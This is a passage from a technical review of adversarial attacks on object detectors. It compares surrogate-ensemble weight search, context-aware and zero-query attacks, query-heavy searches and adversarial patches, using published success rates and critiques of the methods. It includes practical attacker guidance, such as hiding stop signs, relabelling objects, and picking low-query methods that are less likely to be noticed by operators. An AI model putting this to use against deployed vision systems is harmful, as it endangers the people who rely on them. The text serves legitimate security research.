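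Feedback is harder to use when the victim is a detector. EBAD's outer problem uses the victim's loss, and Cai and colleagues do not explain how an attacker would calculate it from a deployed detector's output. The training loss covers all of a detector's raw predictions, but a deployed system normally returns only the boxes left after it deletes duplicates and those with low confidence. Users also do not see the region proposals that enter Faster R-CNN's loss.

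A practical attacker would need a stand-in, such as the confidence of the target class in boxes that overlap the object. That score is zero until the detector's confidence in the target class passes the reporting threshold, so early tries could tie, as they do against a label-only classifier. The attacker could then use the confidence of the original label, which should drop as the attack gets closer. If the detector returns only boxes and labels, the attacker has no score to guide the search.

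### Extra gradient steps in every round

Each round of the search crafts two new images. The attacker can start PGD from the clean image each time or continue from the best perturbation so far. This choice affects how to interpret every result, because continuing adds gradient steps on the surrogates as well as changing the weights. If the inner attack takes $T$ steps, an image that continues through two rounds has had $3T$ steps, while the transfer attack it is compared with has had $T$.

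The published descriptions suggest that each round continues from a stored perturbation, but they don't settle the matter. In BASES, the crafting routine takes a starting perturbation as an input, which it wouldn't need if the attack always began from the clean image. The outer loop also stores the perturbation from the better try together with its weights. But the pseudocode line that crafts the two new images gives no starting point, and a step labelled "Re-initialize" in one of the paper's diagrams fits either reading. For EBAD, Cai and colleagues say only that the attacker solves the inner problem again in each round.

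Moving weight from one surrogate to another should strengthen the attack on the second and weaken it on the first. In the EBAD experiments on VOC with a query budget of 10, the search instead improved the attack on both. Cai and colleagues report that success rose from 71.1% with balanced weights to 86.0% on Faster R-CNN, and from 85.7% to 96.9% on YOLOv3. The change in weights may therefore not explain the whole gain. Extra gradient steps would also raise both rates, as would counting a surrogate as fooled if any of the submitted images fooled it, which the paper does not rule out.

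To isolate the effect of the new weights, the attacker could keep the starting weights fixed, run PGD for as many steps as the search uses in total, and submit the image along the way as often as the search does. Any advantage the search still had would come from the new weights. Cai and colleagues report no such control for EBAD, so its gain from queries is best attributed to the whole procedure, including extra tries and possibly longer optimization.

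### Computing cost

The search shifts work from the victim to the attacker's machine. Each query requires a full PGD run on every surrogate, so the computation grows with the number of queries, surrogates and steps. The attacker also needs enough memory to hold the models, and Cai and colleagues list memory and computing load among the limitations of their method.

The load is still modest. On a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, Cai and colleagues measured these average times:

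| Victim | Image size | Two surrogates | Five surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 375 × 500 | 0.5 seconds per query | 1 second per query |
| Segmenter | 512 × 1024 | 2.5 seconds per query | 5.5 seconds per query |

Attacking a detector with five surrogates and five queries therefore takes about 5 seconds per image. Attacking a segmenter with 20 queries takes about 50 seconds with two surrogates and nearly two minutes with five. Attacks on segmenters are slower partly because the images have almost three times as many pixels.

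These times are short enough for an attacker who prepares images in advance, but too long for live video. Cai and colleagues used five surrogates to attack RetinaNet frame by frame in video clips, so that it missed jets and labeled cars as cows. At 30 frames per second, one second of such video would take about two and a half minutes to prepare if every frame used all five queries.

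## How much a few queries add against detectors

The main evidence on weight search against detectors comes from the experiment in which Cai and colleagues also measured balancing. Both tests used the same images, two surrogates, five victims and relabelling goal, but for weight search the attacker could use up to five queries per image and stopped as soon as the victim output the target class.

On VOC images with a pixel budget of 10, attacks with balanced weights alone fooled the five victim models 27.9% of the time on average. Searching over the weights raised this to 48.7%. The gains ranged from 16.8 points for DETR (12.2% to 29.0%) to 23.2 points for Libra R-CNN (33.4% to 56.6%), far more than the standard error of about 2 points.

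In the paper's introduction, Cai and colleagues report a success rate of 29–53% with five queries, but the rates in their table range from 29.0% to 57.4%. The 53% matches the result for RetinaNet, and the rates for Libra R-CNN and FreeAnchor were higher.

Against RetinaNet, the attack used roughly 3.1 to 3.8 queries per image on average. This estimate assumes that the no-query result stands for the first submission, so 30.9% of attacks succeeded with one query. Another 22.3% succeeded with two to five queries, and the remaining 46.8% failed after all five.

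### What the queries are worth

The same experiment covers three pixel budgets on two datasets. The table gives the average targeted success rate, in percent, over the five victim models. The COCO figures come from the supplement by Cai and colleagues.

| Images | Pixel budget | Search from equal weights | Balanced, no queries | Balanced, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 10 | 24.2 | 27.9 | 48.7 |
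| VOC | 20 | 38.7 | 43.0 | 67.3 |
| VOC | 30 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 76.1 |
| COCO | 10 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 30.6 |
| COCO | 20 | 24.6 | 26.5 | 49.7 |
| COCO | 30 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 57.6 |

Five queries helped about as much as tripling the pixel budget. On VOC, the search reached 48.7% at a budget of 10, while the balanced attack without queries needed a budget of 30 to reach 48.0%. On COCO, the same attacks reached 30.6% and 31.4%. An attacker who wants the change to stay invisible can therefore use queries instead of a larger perturbation.

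When the search started from equal weights, five queries never did better on average than balancing alone, which uses no queries. With 10 queries, the search from equal weights beat balancing alone only against DETR, by 15.4% to 12.2%.

Cai and colleagues also write that their method's success rate is over four times the baseline's. That baseline adds up the losses without balancing them and uses no queries, so the ratio includes the effect of balancing. Compared with the balanced attack, the search multiplied the success rate on VOC by 1.7 at a budget of 10 queries and by 1.6 at the two larger budgets.

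Success rates were lower on COCO than on VOC throughout. Poor transfer is only part of the reason, because the attack also did worse on COCO against the attacker's own models, even with full access to them. Without queries, the balanced attack succeeded against Faster R-CNN on 57.2% of COCO images and 71.1% of VOC images, and against YOLOv3 on 65.3% and 85.7%. The search still nearly doubled the average success rate on COCO at a budget of 10 queries.

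Replacing YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR in the surrogate pair gave a larger gain. With a budget of 20 on VOC, the search raised the average from 41.4% to 71.7% for the new pair, compared with 43.0% to 67.3% for the original. The benefit of the search therefore doesn't depend on YOLOv3, although both pairs included Faster R-CNN.

### More surrogates with the same five queries

Cai and colleagues then enlarged the ensemble, keeping the budget at 10 and the limit at five queries. They added FCOS, Grid R-CNN (a two-stage detector that locates each box by a grid of points), and SSD, in that order. The table gives targeted success rates on VOC in percent.

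| Surrogates | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox | FreeAnchor | DETR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | 53.2 | 56.6 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 29.0 | 48.7 |
| With FCOS | 63.1 | 62.0 | 57.3 | 66.6 | 38.0 | 57.4 |
| With FCOS and Grid R-CNN | 68.7 | 71.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 49.6 | 66.3 |
| With FCOS, Grid R-CNN and SSD | 68.9 | 70.2 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 53.2 | 67.7 |

The third and fourth surrogates each added about 9 points to the average, and the fifth, SSD, added 1.4. SSD helped mainly against FreeAnchor and DETR, while the figure for Libra R-CNN fell slightly. Cai and colleagues tested only one order of adding models, so the small gain from SSD could mean that four surrogates are nearly enough, or just that SSD is a poor surrogate for these victims.

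The first result in the original table, 28.7%, comes from an attack with a single surrogate and no weight search, so only the rise from 48.7% to 67.7% compares attacks with the same query limit.

Even that comparison can't separate the effect of a better starting image from that of a better search, because the ensemble-size table has no results without queries. The starting image probably matters more, because the success rate kept rising as the ensemble grew, even though five queries are enough to adjust every weight with two surrogates but fewer than half of the weights with five.

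Some victims were also easier to fool than a model the attacker had full access to. With five surrogates, the attack succeeded on 77.6% of images against FreeAnchor, which was hidden, and on 73.5% against FCOS, which was in the ensemble. FCOS may be hard to relabel. The attacker also uses the victim's outputs to decide which image to keep and when to stop, while FCOS's outputs do not affect those decisions.

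### Making an object disappear

The BASES paper includes a smaller detector experiment with an easier goal: making the detector miss the stop sign in each of 100 images. The attack had a pixel budget of 16 and up to 50 queries. With two surrogates, it succeeded against RetinaNet on 27% of images at the first try and on 81% after the search. With five, it succeeded on all 100 images and took about two queries on average.

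If the average is two queries, at least half of the images needed no more than two. In two queries, the attacker tries only the starting weights and one small change to one of them, so success on those images came mostly from the five surrogates. With only 100 images, the true success rate could still be as low as about 97%.

The two-surrogate attack is limited by its small search space. It varies only the ratio between the two models, which fifty queries explore thoroughly, so for the 19 images that still failed, probably no mixture of the two would hide the sign from RetinaNet.

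Vanishing is easier than relabelling because the attacker has many ways to succeed. A detector reports an object only if the confidence of some box passes a threshold. To hide a person, the attacker has to lower the "person" score, and the lost confidence can move to the background or spread over several other classes. To turn the person into a car, the attacker has to raise the score of one particular class from near zero to above the threshold, in a box that overlaps the person. The pixel changes that make a detector report a car may also differ between detectors, while damage to the features that mark a person is more likely to affect them all.

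Vanishing is harder in one respect, because a detector usually produces several overlapping candidate boxes for the same object and all of them have to fall below the threshold. Relabelling needs only one box with the target label. The results suggest that this difference matters less. In the EBAD experiments with equal weights and no queries, relabelling succeeded against RetinaNet on 11.6% of images at a budget of 10 and 16.9% at a budget of 20. The first try at hiding stop signs reached 27% at a budget of 16. The comparison is loose because the images differ and the stop-sign test covers a single class.

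In another test, Cai and colleagues used EBAD with five surrogates and 10 queries to hide objects from ATSS, a one-stage detector. Its mAP fell from 0.54 to 0.00, so the attack removed almost every correct detection.

### Success against the number of queries

Cai and colleagues also plotted the targeted success rate for up to 10 queries. The rate rose most in the first two steps and then levelled off, so a limit above five would have added little.

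The slowdown appears within the first five queries. Against RetinaNet, the first query succeeded on 30.9% of images. The rest of the search succeeded on about a third of the remaining images, or roughly 9% of those still left at each query if the rate was constant.

There are two plausible reasons for this. With two surrogates, the search soon tries the useful ratios near its starting point. Attacks on easy images also succeed first, so the later queries go to the hard ones.

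### Adapting to the victim or just trying again

Cai and colleagues attribute the gain to adapting the weights to the victim, but some of it must come from having five tries instead of one.

If the tries were independent, retrying alone would explain more than the whole gain. With a 30.9% chance each time, at least one of five tries would succeed with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.309)^5 \approx 0.84$$

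The observed figure for RetinaNet is 53.2%. For DETR, the same calculation gives 48%, but the observed figure is 29.0%. The tries are therefore strongly correlated, so an image that resists the first perturbation tends to resist the next ones too. This is unsurprising because the perturbations come from the same surrogates with slightly different weights.

Correlation limits what blind retrying can achieve, but it doesn't rule it out as the explanation. Suppose each image has its own fixed chance of yielding to any one try, and that these chances vary across images according to a beta distribution, a standard model for proportions with two parameters $a$ and $b$. The probability that $n$ blind tries all fail is then

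$$\prod_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{b+k}{a+b+k}$$

With $a = 0.278$ and $b = 0.622$, the average chance per try is 30.9% and the correlation between two tries on the same image is about 0.53. The table compares this hypothetical attacker with one whose tries are independent.

| Tries | Success if tries are independent | Success if tries have a correlation of 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 52.3% | 41.0% |
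| 3 | 67.0% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 50.5% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 53.3% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 61.2% |

The correlated attacker uses the victim's answers only to decide when to stop. It reaches 53.3% after five tries, almost exactly the observed 53.2%, because its parameters were chosen to give that match. Its curve also rises fastest at the start and then flattens, as the EBAD curve does, so researchers can't tell from the final success rate or the shape of the curve whether the search adapts. They would have to measure how strongly blind tries are correlated.

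A control with random weights would test whether the search adapts to the victim. The attacker would draw each new set of weights at random, within the same distance of the balanced start, and submit the same number of images. Neither the EBAD paper nor its supplement reports such a control, and the published tables omit the search's final weights. If the search adapts, those weights should differ systematically between victims, for example with more weight on Faster R-CNN when the victim is Libra R-CNN, its close relative.

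Some evidence suggests that the weights are not the whole explanation. When the search started from equal weights at a budget of 10, success against the surrogate Faster R-CNN rose from 27.9% to 61.4%, even though modest changes to the weights would leave YOLOv3 dominant. Success against YOLOv3 also rose, from 91.5% to 99.4%. Extra gradient steps could account for both increases, because YOLOv3's gradient usually shrinks once its loss is low, and Faster R-CNN then determines the direction for more of the pixels. A very large change in the weights could also explain the increase for Faster R-CNN, but it would not obviously explain the one for YOLOv3.

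The BASES replay attack on label-only classifiers raises the same doubt, because feedback from a model other than the one under attack was enough for most images. But that ensemble was much larger and included models closely related to the victims, so the result may not carry over to an ensemble of two detectors.

More recent attacks don't settle the question because they search over other things. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector's scores to choose the position, texture and size of a visible patch. Navaratnarajah and colleagues look for a minimal set of pixels sufficient to cause a detection, and attack those pixels.

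### An independent re-run

Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD themselves on the 5,000 images of the COCO validation set, with the same two surrogates and a pixel budget of 10. They compared one query with ten and measured how far the victim's mAP fell, as a percentage of its value on clean images.

| Victim | Surrogates | One query | Ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | 23.58 | 22.55 |
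| YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | 19.69 | 19.70 |
| Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | 24.26 | 22.37 |
| YOLOv3 | YOLOv3 | 25.75 | 21.97 |

Nine more queries did not increase the damage in any of the four cases. However, both victims were also surrogates, so this was a white-box test with no hidden model for the search to adapt to. Overall mAP is also a poor measure of this attack, because the search selects whichever image comes closer to relabelling the one chosen object, even if that image does less damage to the rest of the scene. The attack can therefore get better at relabelling while mAP stays the same.

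With only one surrogate, there are no weights to search, so the last two rows come close to a control with fixed weights. Any difference between one and ten queries must come from the extra rounds, which slightly reduced the damage. The test does not show whether extra rounds raise the targeted success rate against a hidden victim.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the lack of improvement comes from how PGD proceeds. They observed that the average change per pixel began near the limit of 10 and fell to around 5 after several steps, which made the perturbation weaker and less visible. Their distortion figures fit this explanation poorly. For the two-surrogate attack on Faster R-CNN, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely the attacked image matches the original, was 31.96 with one query and 31.76 with ten. These values correspond to typical changes of about 6.4 and 6.6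 levels per pixel, so the perturbation was slightly larger after ten queries than after one.

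## Other ways to use queries against detectors

Weight search uses the victim model's outputs only to adjust each surrogate's weight. An attacker can instead use them to relabel other objects in the scene or to change the pixels directly. Published alternatives range from attacks that send a single image to searches that take thousands of queries.

### Relabelling other objects as well

A detector processes the whole image, so an object's surroundings can affect the label it receives. The context-aware attack by Cai and colleagues exploits this. Suppose the attacker wants a detector to report a bird as a table. Tables often appear with chairs, so the perturbation also tries to turn a second bird into a chair, and it may create a chair where there is none. Cai and colleagues call these extra objects helpers. The attack works as follows:

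1. From a set of ordinary photographs, the attacker counts how often each pair of classes appears together and records their typical distances and sizes.
2. The attacker crafts a perturbation on the surrogates that relabels only the chosen object, and submits the image.
3. If the victim does not report the target label there, the attacker adds a helper. Its label is a random draw that favours classes often seen with the target label. Existing objects become helpers first, and after that the attacker adds new ones.
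4. The attacker crafts and submits a new image, and continues until the attack succeeds or there are five helpers.

The attack takes at most six queries. The attacker checks only whether each attempt worked, so the victim model needs to return only boxes and labels, not confidence scores.

Cai and colleagues tested whether the choice of helpers matters by running three versions of the attack on 500 images from each dataset, with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates. One changed only the chosen object, one added helpers with random labels and positions, and one chose helpers by context. The table gives the average targeted success rate, in percent, on the five victims from the EBAD experiments.

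| Images | Pixel budget | Chosen object only | Random helpers | Helpers chosen by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 10 | 16.4 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| VOC | 20 | 27.2 | 37.8 | 43.2 |
| VOC | 30 | 33.7 | 44.4 | 49.4 |
| COCO | 10 | 8.8 | 12.0 | 15.5 |
| COCO | 20 | 16.9 | 25.6 | 27.8 |
| COCO | 30 | 20.4 | 29.3 | 32.2 |

Random helpers account for about half of the total gain on COCO at a budget of 10, and for two thirds or more in the other rows. Choosing helpers by context adds another 2 to 5 points. Against DETR, with VOC images and a budget of 20, the attack scored 14.4% without helpers, 28.0% with random helpers and 34.0% with chosen ones. On COCO at the same budget, random and chosen helpers scored about the same against DETR, at 20.2% and 20.0%.

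The gain from random helpers may come from disturbing the rest of the scene, which could weaken the evidence for the original label, or from having more tries. The versions with helpers get up to six tries, while the version without them appears to get one. Cai and colleagues do not report a version that tries six different perturbations of the chosen object alone, which would separate the two effects.

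In the EBAD experiments, the same two surrogates with balanced losses and no queries came within 1.5 points of the context-chosen helpers in all six rows. The context-aware attack used a fixed 4:1 ratio between the losses, so its helpers and extra tries gained about as much as a better ratio would have. Cai and colleagues report that weight search beat the context-aware attack by a factor of more than 1.5, but that margin includes the benefit of balancing. They do not report an attack that combines helpers with balanced weights.

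### Choosing one attempt from a table

*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that never queries the victim. The paper also assumes that the victim checks the labels it detects and flags a possible attack if any two of them never appeared together in a training image. An image with a person, a boat and a stop sign would fail this check if no training image contained both a boat and a stop sign.

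The attacker prepares a 20-by-20 table of the VOC classes in advance. Each cell records how often a perturbation turns one class into another on the surrogate, at a given pixel budget. For a new image, the attacker fixes the target label of the chosen object and lists the classes that appear with that label in photographs. The attacker gives every other object the label from that list with the highest success rate in the table, then crafts one perturbation for the whole scene and sends it once.

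Building the table takes a lot of work, because the attacker has to measure every pair of classes again for each surrogate and budget. As printed, the algorithm also compares each new label only with the target label, so two helpers might clash with each other and fail the check.

With Faster R-CNN as the only surrogate and a budget of 20, the attack succeeded on 44.0% of VOC images against RetinaNet, 51.4% against Libra R-CNN and 53.4% against FoveaBox. Picking labels at random from those that fit the target gave 39.6%, 50.4% and 51.0%, so the table of success rates added only 1 to 4 percentage points.

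Completely random labels gave 24% to 31%, mostly because of the check. Even against Faster R-CNN itself, they never exceeded 37% as the budget rose from 10 to 50, while labels that fit the target reached 65% to 92%.

The results also depend on the surrogate. When Cai and colleagues used Libra R-CNN instead, the rate at a budget of 20 fell from 44.0% to 27.2% against RetinaNet and from 53.4% to 37.6% against FoveaBox.

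### Why the zero-query figures are hard to compare

In the EBAD supplement, Cai and colleagues report lower results for the zero-query attack than for weight search with Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, which reached 70.5% to 74.9% on the same three victims. Weight search used queries and a second surrogate, and its attacks did not have to pass a context check.

The check probably lowers the success rate a lot, perhaps by about half. At a budget of 10, with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and one object to relabel, the attack with the check succeeded 14.8%, 14.0% and 20.2% of the time on the three victims. Nearly the same attack without the check succeeded 30% to 31% of the time in the EBAD experiments, though other details may differ between the two experiments.

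In the zero-query paper, Cai and colleagues also tested the helper strategy with queries, again with Faster R-CNN alone and with the check in place. The table compares the averages for RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox on VOC images.

| Attack | Surrogates | Attempts | Context check | Budget 10 | Budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware, original version | Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | Up to 6 | No | 25.5 | 41.7 |
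| Helper strategy, later version | Faster R-CNN | Up to 6 | Yes | 40.7 | 61.7 |
| Zero-query | Faster R-CNN | 1 | Yes | 26.3 | 49.6 |
| Weight search from balanced weights | Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | Up to 5 | No | 52.3 | 69.8 |

The later version of the helper strategy did much better than the original, despite one fewer surrogate and a harder test. At a budget of 20, this cuts weight search's lead from 28 points to 8. The later version also gives the target label to objects that overlap the chosen one, which may explain part of the improvement, and Faster R-CNN alone may be a better choice than the 4:1 pair. Weight search is still ahead, but probably by less than the original context-aware results suggest.

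### Searching over the pixels

The attacks described so far all take their perturbations from surrogates. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses no surrogates and searches directly for pixel changes that affect the victim. Suppressing an object's strongest box is not enough, because an overlapping box can take its place.

The PRFA attack perturbs whole regions of the image. At each step it places squares at random positions in the areas where the victim has detected objects, and reverses the sign of the perturbation in half of each square. It then queries the victim with the new image and keeps the change if it improves the attack. The squares start at 5% of the image area and shrink during the search. PRFA changes four positions at once in the early steps and one at a time later.

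PRFA cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 0.51 to 0.21 on the first 100 images of the COCO validation set, using an average of 3,331 queries per image out of a limit of 4,000. A version of Square Attack adapted to detectors cut it to 0.28. On FCOS, Square Attack did slightly better, reducing mAP to 0.21, compared with 0.23 for PRFA. The averages are close to the limit, so many searches probably used all their queries.

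Images from such a search can also work against other detectors. Images that PRFA made by querying Faster R-CNN lowered FCOS's mAP to 0.27, while the best of three gradient attacks on Faster R-CNN lowered it to 0.42. An attacker who can query one detector freely could use it to prepare images for another, without the weights of either.

### Starting a long search from surrogates

GARSDC, a later attack from an overlapping group, brings surrogates back as a starting point. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes its genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters several candidate perturbations and keeps the better ones. The algorithm works on small random patches because a full image has more than two million values to choose. It rewards false detections as well as missed objects.

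Liang and colleagues reviewed more than 40 detectors and found that over 80% had backbones from the ResNet family. Perturbations transferred well between detectors with similar backbones, so Liang's team started the search with two perturbations, one from Faster R-CNN with a ResNet backbone and one from SSD with a VGG16 backbone, each computed with 20 gradient steps.

When Liang and colleagues started PRFA from the ResNet-based perturbation, the mAP of GFL, a one-stage detector with a backbone derived from ResNet, fell to 0.21 instead of 0.31. The mAP of YOLOX, which has its own backbone, stayed at 0.31. Adding the VGG-based perturbation to GARSDC cut the average number of queries on GFL from 3,037 to 1,838 and lowered the mAP of YOLOX from 0.31 to 0.23. Using varied surrogates therefore helped even when the attack went on to make thousands of queries.

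The gains vary considerably between victims:

| Victim | Clean mAP | mAP after PRFA | mAP after GARSDC | Average queries, GARSDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1,837 |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3,106 |
| GFL | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 1,838 |
| CenterNet | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2,817 |
| YOLOX | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 2,691 |
| DetectoRS | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 2,938 |

### Ten queries against thousands

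In the EBAD supplement, Cai and colleagues compare these two attacks with EBAD on the ATSS detector. PRFA lowers mAP to 0.20 after 3,500 queries and GARSDC lowers it to 0.04 after 1,837, while EBAD with five surrogates lowers it to 0.00 after 10.

It is unclear whether the pixel budgets match. PRFA and GARSDC both allow a change of 0.05 on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 12.75 on a 0 to 255 scale. Cai and colleagues state no budget for EBAD's result, but the five surrogates come from an experiment with a budget of 10. If they kept that budget, EBAD won with a slightly smaller perturbation. If they used 20 or 30, as in their other tests, the larger budget gave EBAD a clear advantage. They describe the other two attacks' perturbations as clearly visible and their own as imperceptible, but judging that also requires knowing the budget.

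The figures for PRFA and GARSDC are also identical to those in the original papers, so Cai and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the attacks. Comparing the attacks on ATSS is fair in one respect, because GARSDC did best on that victim, but it leaves out harder cases such as YOLOX and DetectoRS.

The comparison also omits the five surrogates without queries, so most of the damage may come from the surrogates, as in the BASES stop-sign test. The result is good evidence that a varied ensemble can replace thousands of queries on a fairly ordinary detector, but it gives little indication of how much the weight search contributed.

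### Recent attacks without surrogates

Two newer attacks on detectors use only the victim model, without surrogates. To find which pixels cause a detection, BlackCAtt (Navaratnarajah et al., December 2025) covers parts of the image, checks whether the detection survives, and ranks the pixels by importance. From this ranking it extracts a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the detection when everything else is masked, and it adds noise only to those pixels. In about 62% of cases, part of this set lay outside the object's box.

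In its basic form, BlackCAtt needs only the detector's boxes and labels. On a recent YOLO model, with a limit on how different the image may look, it removed the detection in roughly 30% of cases and changed the label in about 20%. Noise placed around the edge of the box removed the detection in 10% of cases.

When the victim also returns confidences, the same pixel sets can guide other attacks. Sparse-RS, a random search that changes at most 0.5% of the pixels, removed the detection in 76.9% of cases with 432 queries on average. BlackCAtt's sparse attack succeeded in 58.2% of cases with 133 queries, and its changes to the image were much less noticeable.

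However, these averages leave out the roughly 2,125 further calls per image needed to find the pixels. An attacker who reuses the pixel set for several goals can spread those calls across them, but for a single attack BlackCAtt needs more queries in total than Sparse-RS. The averages also seem to count only successful attacks. Square Attack averaged 274 queries when removing detections, although it failed on most images and could run for 3,500 iterations. Its average would be much higher if the failures had run to the limit and been counted.

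Navaratnarajah and colleagues also ran PRFA on the same YOLO model. The attack removed the detection in 17.7% of cases and changed the label in 0.2%. They limited the average change across the image to about 4 levels per pixel, which made the test much stricter than the original PRFA test. The weak result therefore does not show that newer detectors resist PRFA better.

PatchBandit, a visible-patch attack that MohajerAnsari and colleagues published in June 2026, succeeds only if confidence in the original top class falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or lower.

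| Victim | Success rate | Median queries | Median patch size, share of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 1,079 | 8.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 177 | 0.9% |
| YOLOS, a transformer detector | 59.1% | 290 | 8.3% |

Elsewhere in the paper, MohajerAnsari and colleagues give a median of 49 queries for YOLOv5. The larger figure, 1,079, is safer to use because they also compare a faster variant against it. That variant enlarges the patch sooner and halves the number to 529, with almost the same success rate.

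### What each attack needs from the victim

The attacks differ in what the attacker must have and what the victim must return:

| Attack | Surrogates | Queries per image | Output the attacker reads | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-query | One | None | None | Relabel one object and pass a context check |
| Context-aware | Two | At most 6 | Boxes and labels | Relabel one object |
| Weight search (EBAD) | Two to five | At most 5 or 10 | Boxes, labels and confidences | Relabel or hide objects |
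| PRFA | None | About 2,900 to 3,900 on average | Boxes, labels and confidences | Any errors |
| GARSDC | Two, for the start | About 1,800 to 3,100 on average | Boxes, labels and confidences | Any errors |
| BlackCAtt, basic form | None | About 2,125, plus the attack | Boxes and labels | Hide, relabel or add objects |
| PatchBandit | None | Median of 177 to 1,079 | Boxes, labels and confidences | Hide one object with a patch |

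Many attackers will have access to confidences. Public computer vision services often return the scores of the top few classes (Panebianco, D'Onghia et al., 2025, *How stealthy is stealthy?*). If a service returns only boxes and labels, an attacker with surrogates can still use the context-aware attack, which takes far fewer queries than BlackCAtt.

If the detector returns confidence scores and the attacker has several varied surrogates, a short weight search is a sensible first choice. It was the only one of these few-query methods to score above 50% on relabelling with a budget of 10 queries. The victim's operator is also less likely to notice it than a long search, since firewalls may flag a sudden rise in requests, as Panebianco and colleagues point out.

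A long search makes sense when no mixture of the surrogates fools the victim. GARSDC also starts from surrogates, but it can then move to perturbations that no surrogate would have produced. It suits an attacker who can query cheaply without being noticed, who needs the victim to make any error rather than output a particular label, and who has few surrogates or surrogates unlike the victim. Its results on YOLOX and DetectoRS show that even then a few thousand queries may not be enough.

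An attacker could also run the short search first and use the long one only on the images where it fails. In the BASES stop-sign test, attacks using two surrogates hid the sign on 81% of images within 50 queries. If a long search then took 2,500 queries on each of the other 19%, the average would be at most about 525 queries per image, roughly a fifth of what the long search would use on every image. This is only an illustration, because the 2,500 figure comes from attacks on other victims with a different goal. The best image from the weight search would also be a natural starting point for GARSDC, which begins with perturbations from separate surrogates rather than from a weighted ensemble.

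## Adversarial patches trained on several detectors

Most of the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. An adversarial patch covers only part of an object, and the attacker trains it once on many images, then reuses it in any scene. The attacker can print the patch on a poster or a shirt and needs neither the image file nor any output from the victim model.

With no queries, the attacker can't adapt the patch to the victim, so it has to transfer unaided. Training therefore covers many photographs, many random changes in size, angle and lighting, and sometimes several detectors:

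$$P^* = \arg\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\theta} \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\, L_j\big(f_j(R_\theta(x, P))\big) + \gamma\, \mathrm{TV}(P)$$

Here $R_\theta(x,P)$ is the image $x$ with a copy of the patch $P$ pasted over each target object, and $\theta$ stands for the random changes. $L_j$ usually measures how confidently detector $j$ still finds the objects, and $w_j$ is that detector's weight. The last term, total variation, keeps the patch smooth by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels. Some methods change the weights during training using only the surrogates' losses, whereas weight search uses the victim's outputs.

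Researchers usually score patches by the victim's mAP, or by its average precision (AP) for a single class such as people. Part of any drop in these scores comes from covering the object. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) put a plain grey rectangle on every person, and the AP of a Faster R-CNN fell from 82.2 to 50.0. Researchers therefore have to compare a trained patch with other patches of the same size.

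### An early test of ensembles

Wu and colleagues trained patches on 10,000 COCO photographs of people, using YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. The C4 version proposes regions from features at a single resolution, and the FPN version proposes them from features at several resolutions.

To hide a person, the patch has to lower the score of every candidate box that overlaps them, so Wu and colleagues penalized each box's raw score $S$ by $\max(S+1, 0)^2$. A positive score means that the detector has detected a person, and the penalty is zero once the score is $-1$ or lower. For an ensemble, they summed the penalties over all boxes of all detectors, without weights.

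The table gives the AP for people. The trio used a copy of the FPN detector that Wu and colleagues had retrained from scratch.

| Patch trained on | Faster R-CNN C4 | Faster R-CNN FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey patch | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv2 and FPN | 20.0 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 39.0 |
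| YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and FPN | 21.1 | 24.2 | 13.4 | 29.8 |

On the C4 detector, which no ensemble included, the two-detector patch beat the better single-detector patch by only 0.9 points, and the three-detector patch did no better than either. On YOLOv3, the two-detector patch did far worse than the patch trained on YOLOv2 alone, reducing AP to 39.0 rather than 18.1. Even the three-detector patch, which was trained on YOLOv3, only reduced AP to 29.8.

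The patch trained on the pair scores close to the FPN patch on every detector except YOLOv2. This suggests that the FPN detector dominated the unweighted sum, possibly because it contributed more candidate boxes. The YOLOv2 patch was also unusually good. It beat the FPN patch on the FPN detector and nearly matched YOLOv3's own patch on YOLOv3. In this experiment, the choice of detector mattered more than the number of detectors.

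Wu and colleagues report that ensemble patches were the most effective on photographs from two other datasets, but they tested only the two Faster R-CNN detectors there, and every ensemble included FPN or its retrained copy. When they printed the patches as posters and took 630 photographs at 15 locations, the YOLOv2 patch again gave the lowest AP.

### Flat minima shared by two detectors

A plain sum can be low because the patch fools one detector extremely well, or because it sits in a narrow minimum that a slightly different detector would not share. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, designed the common-weakness attack to avoid both problems. They approximate the loss of model $i$ near the attacked input $x$ by a quadratic around that model's nearest minimum $p_i$. The part that an attacker can still reduce is then

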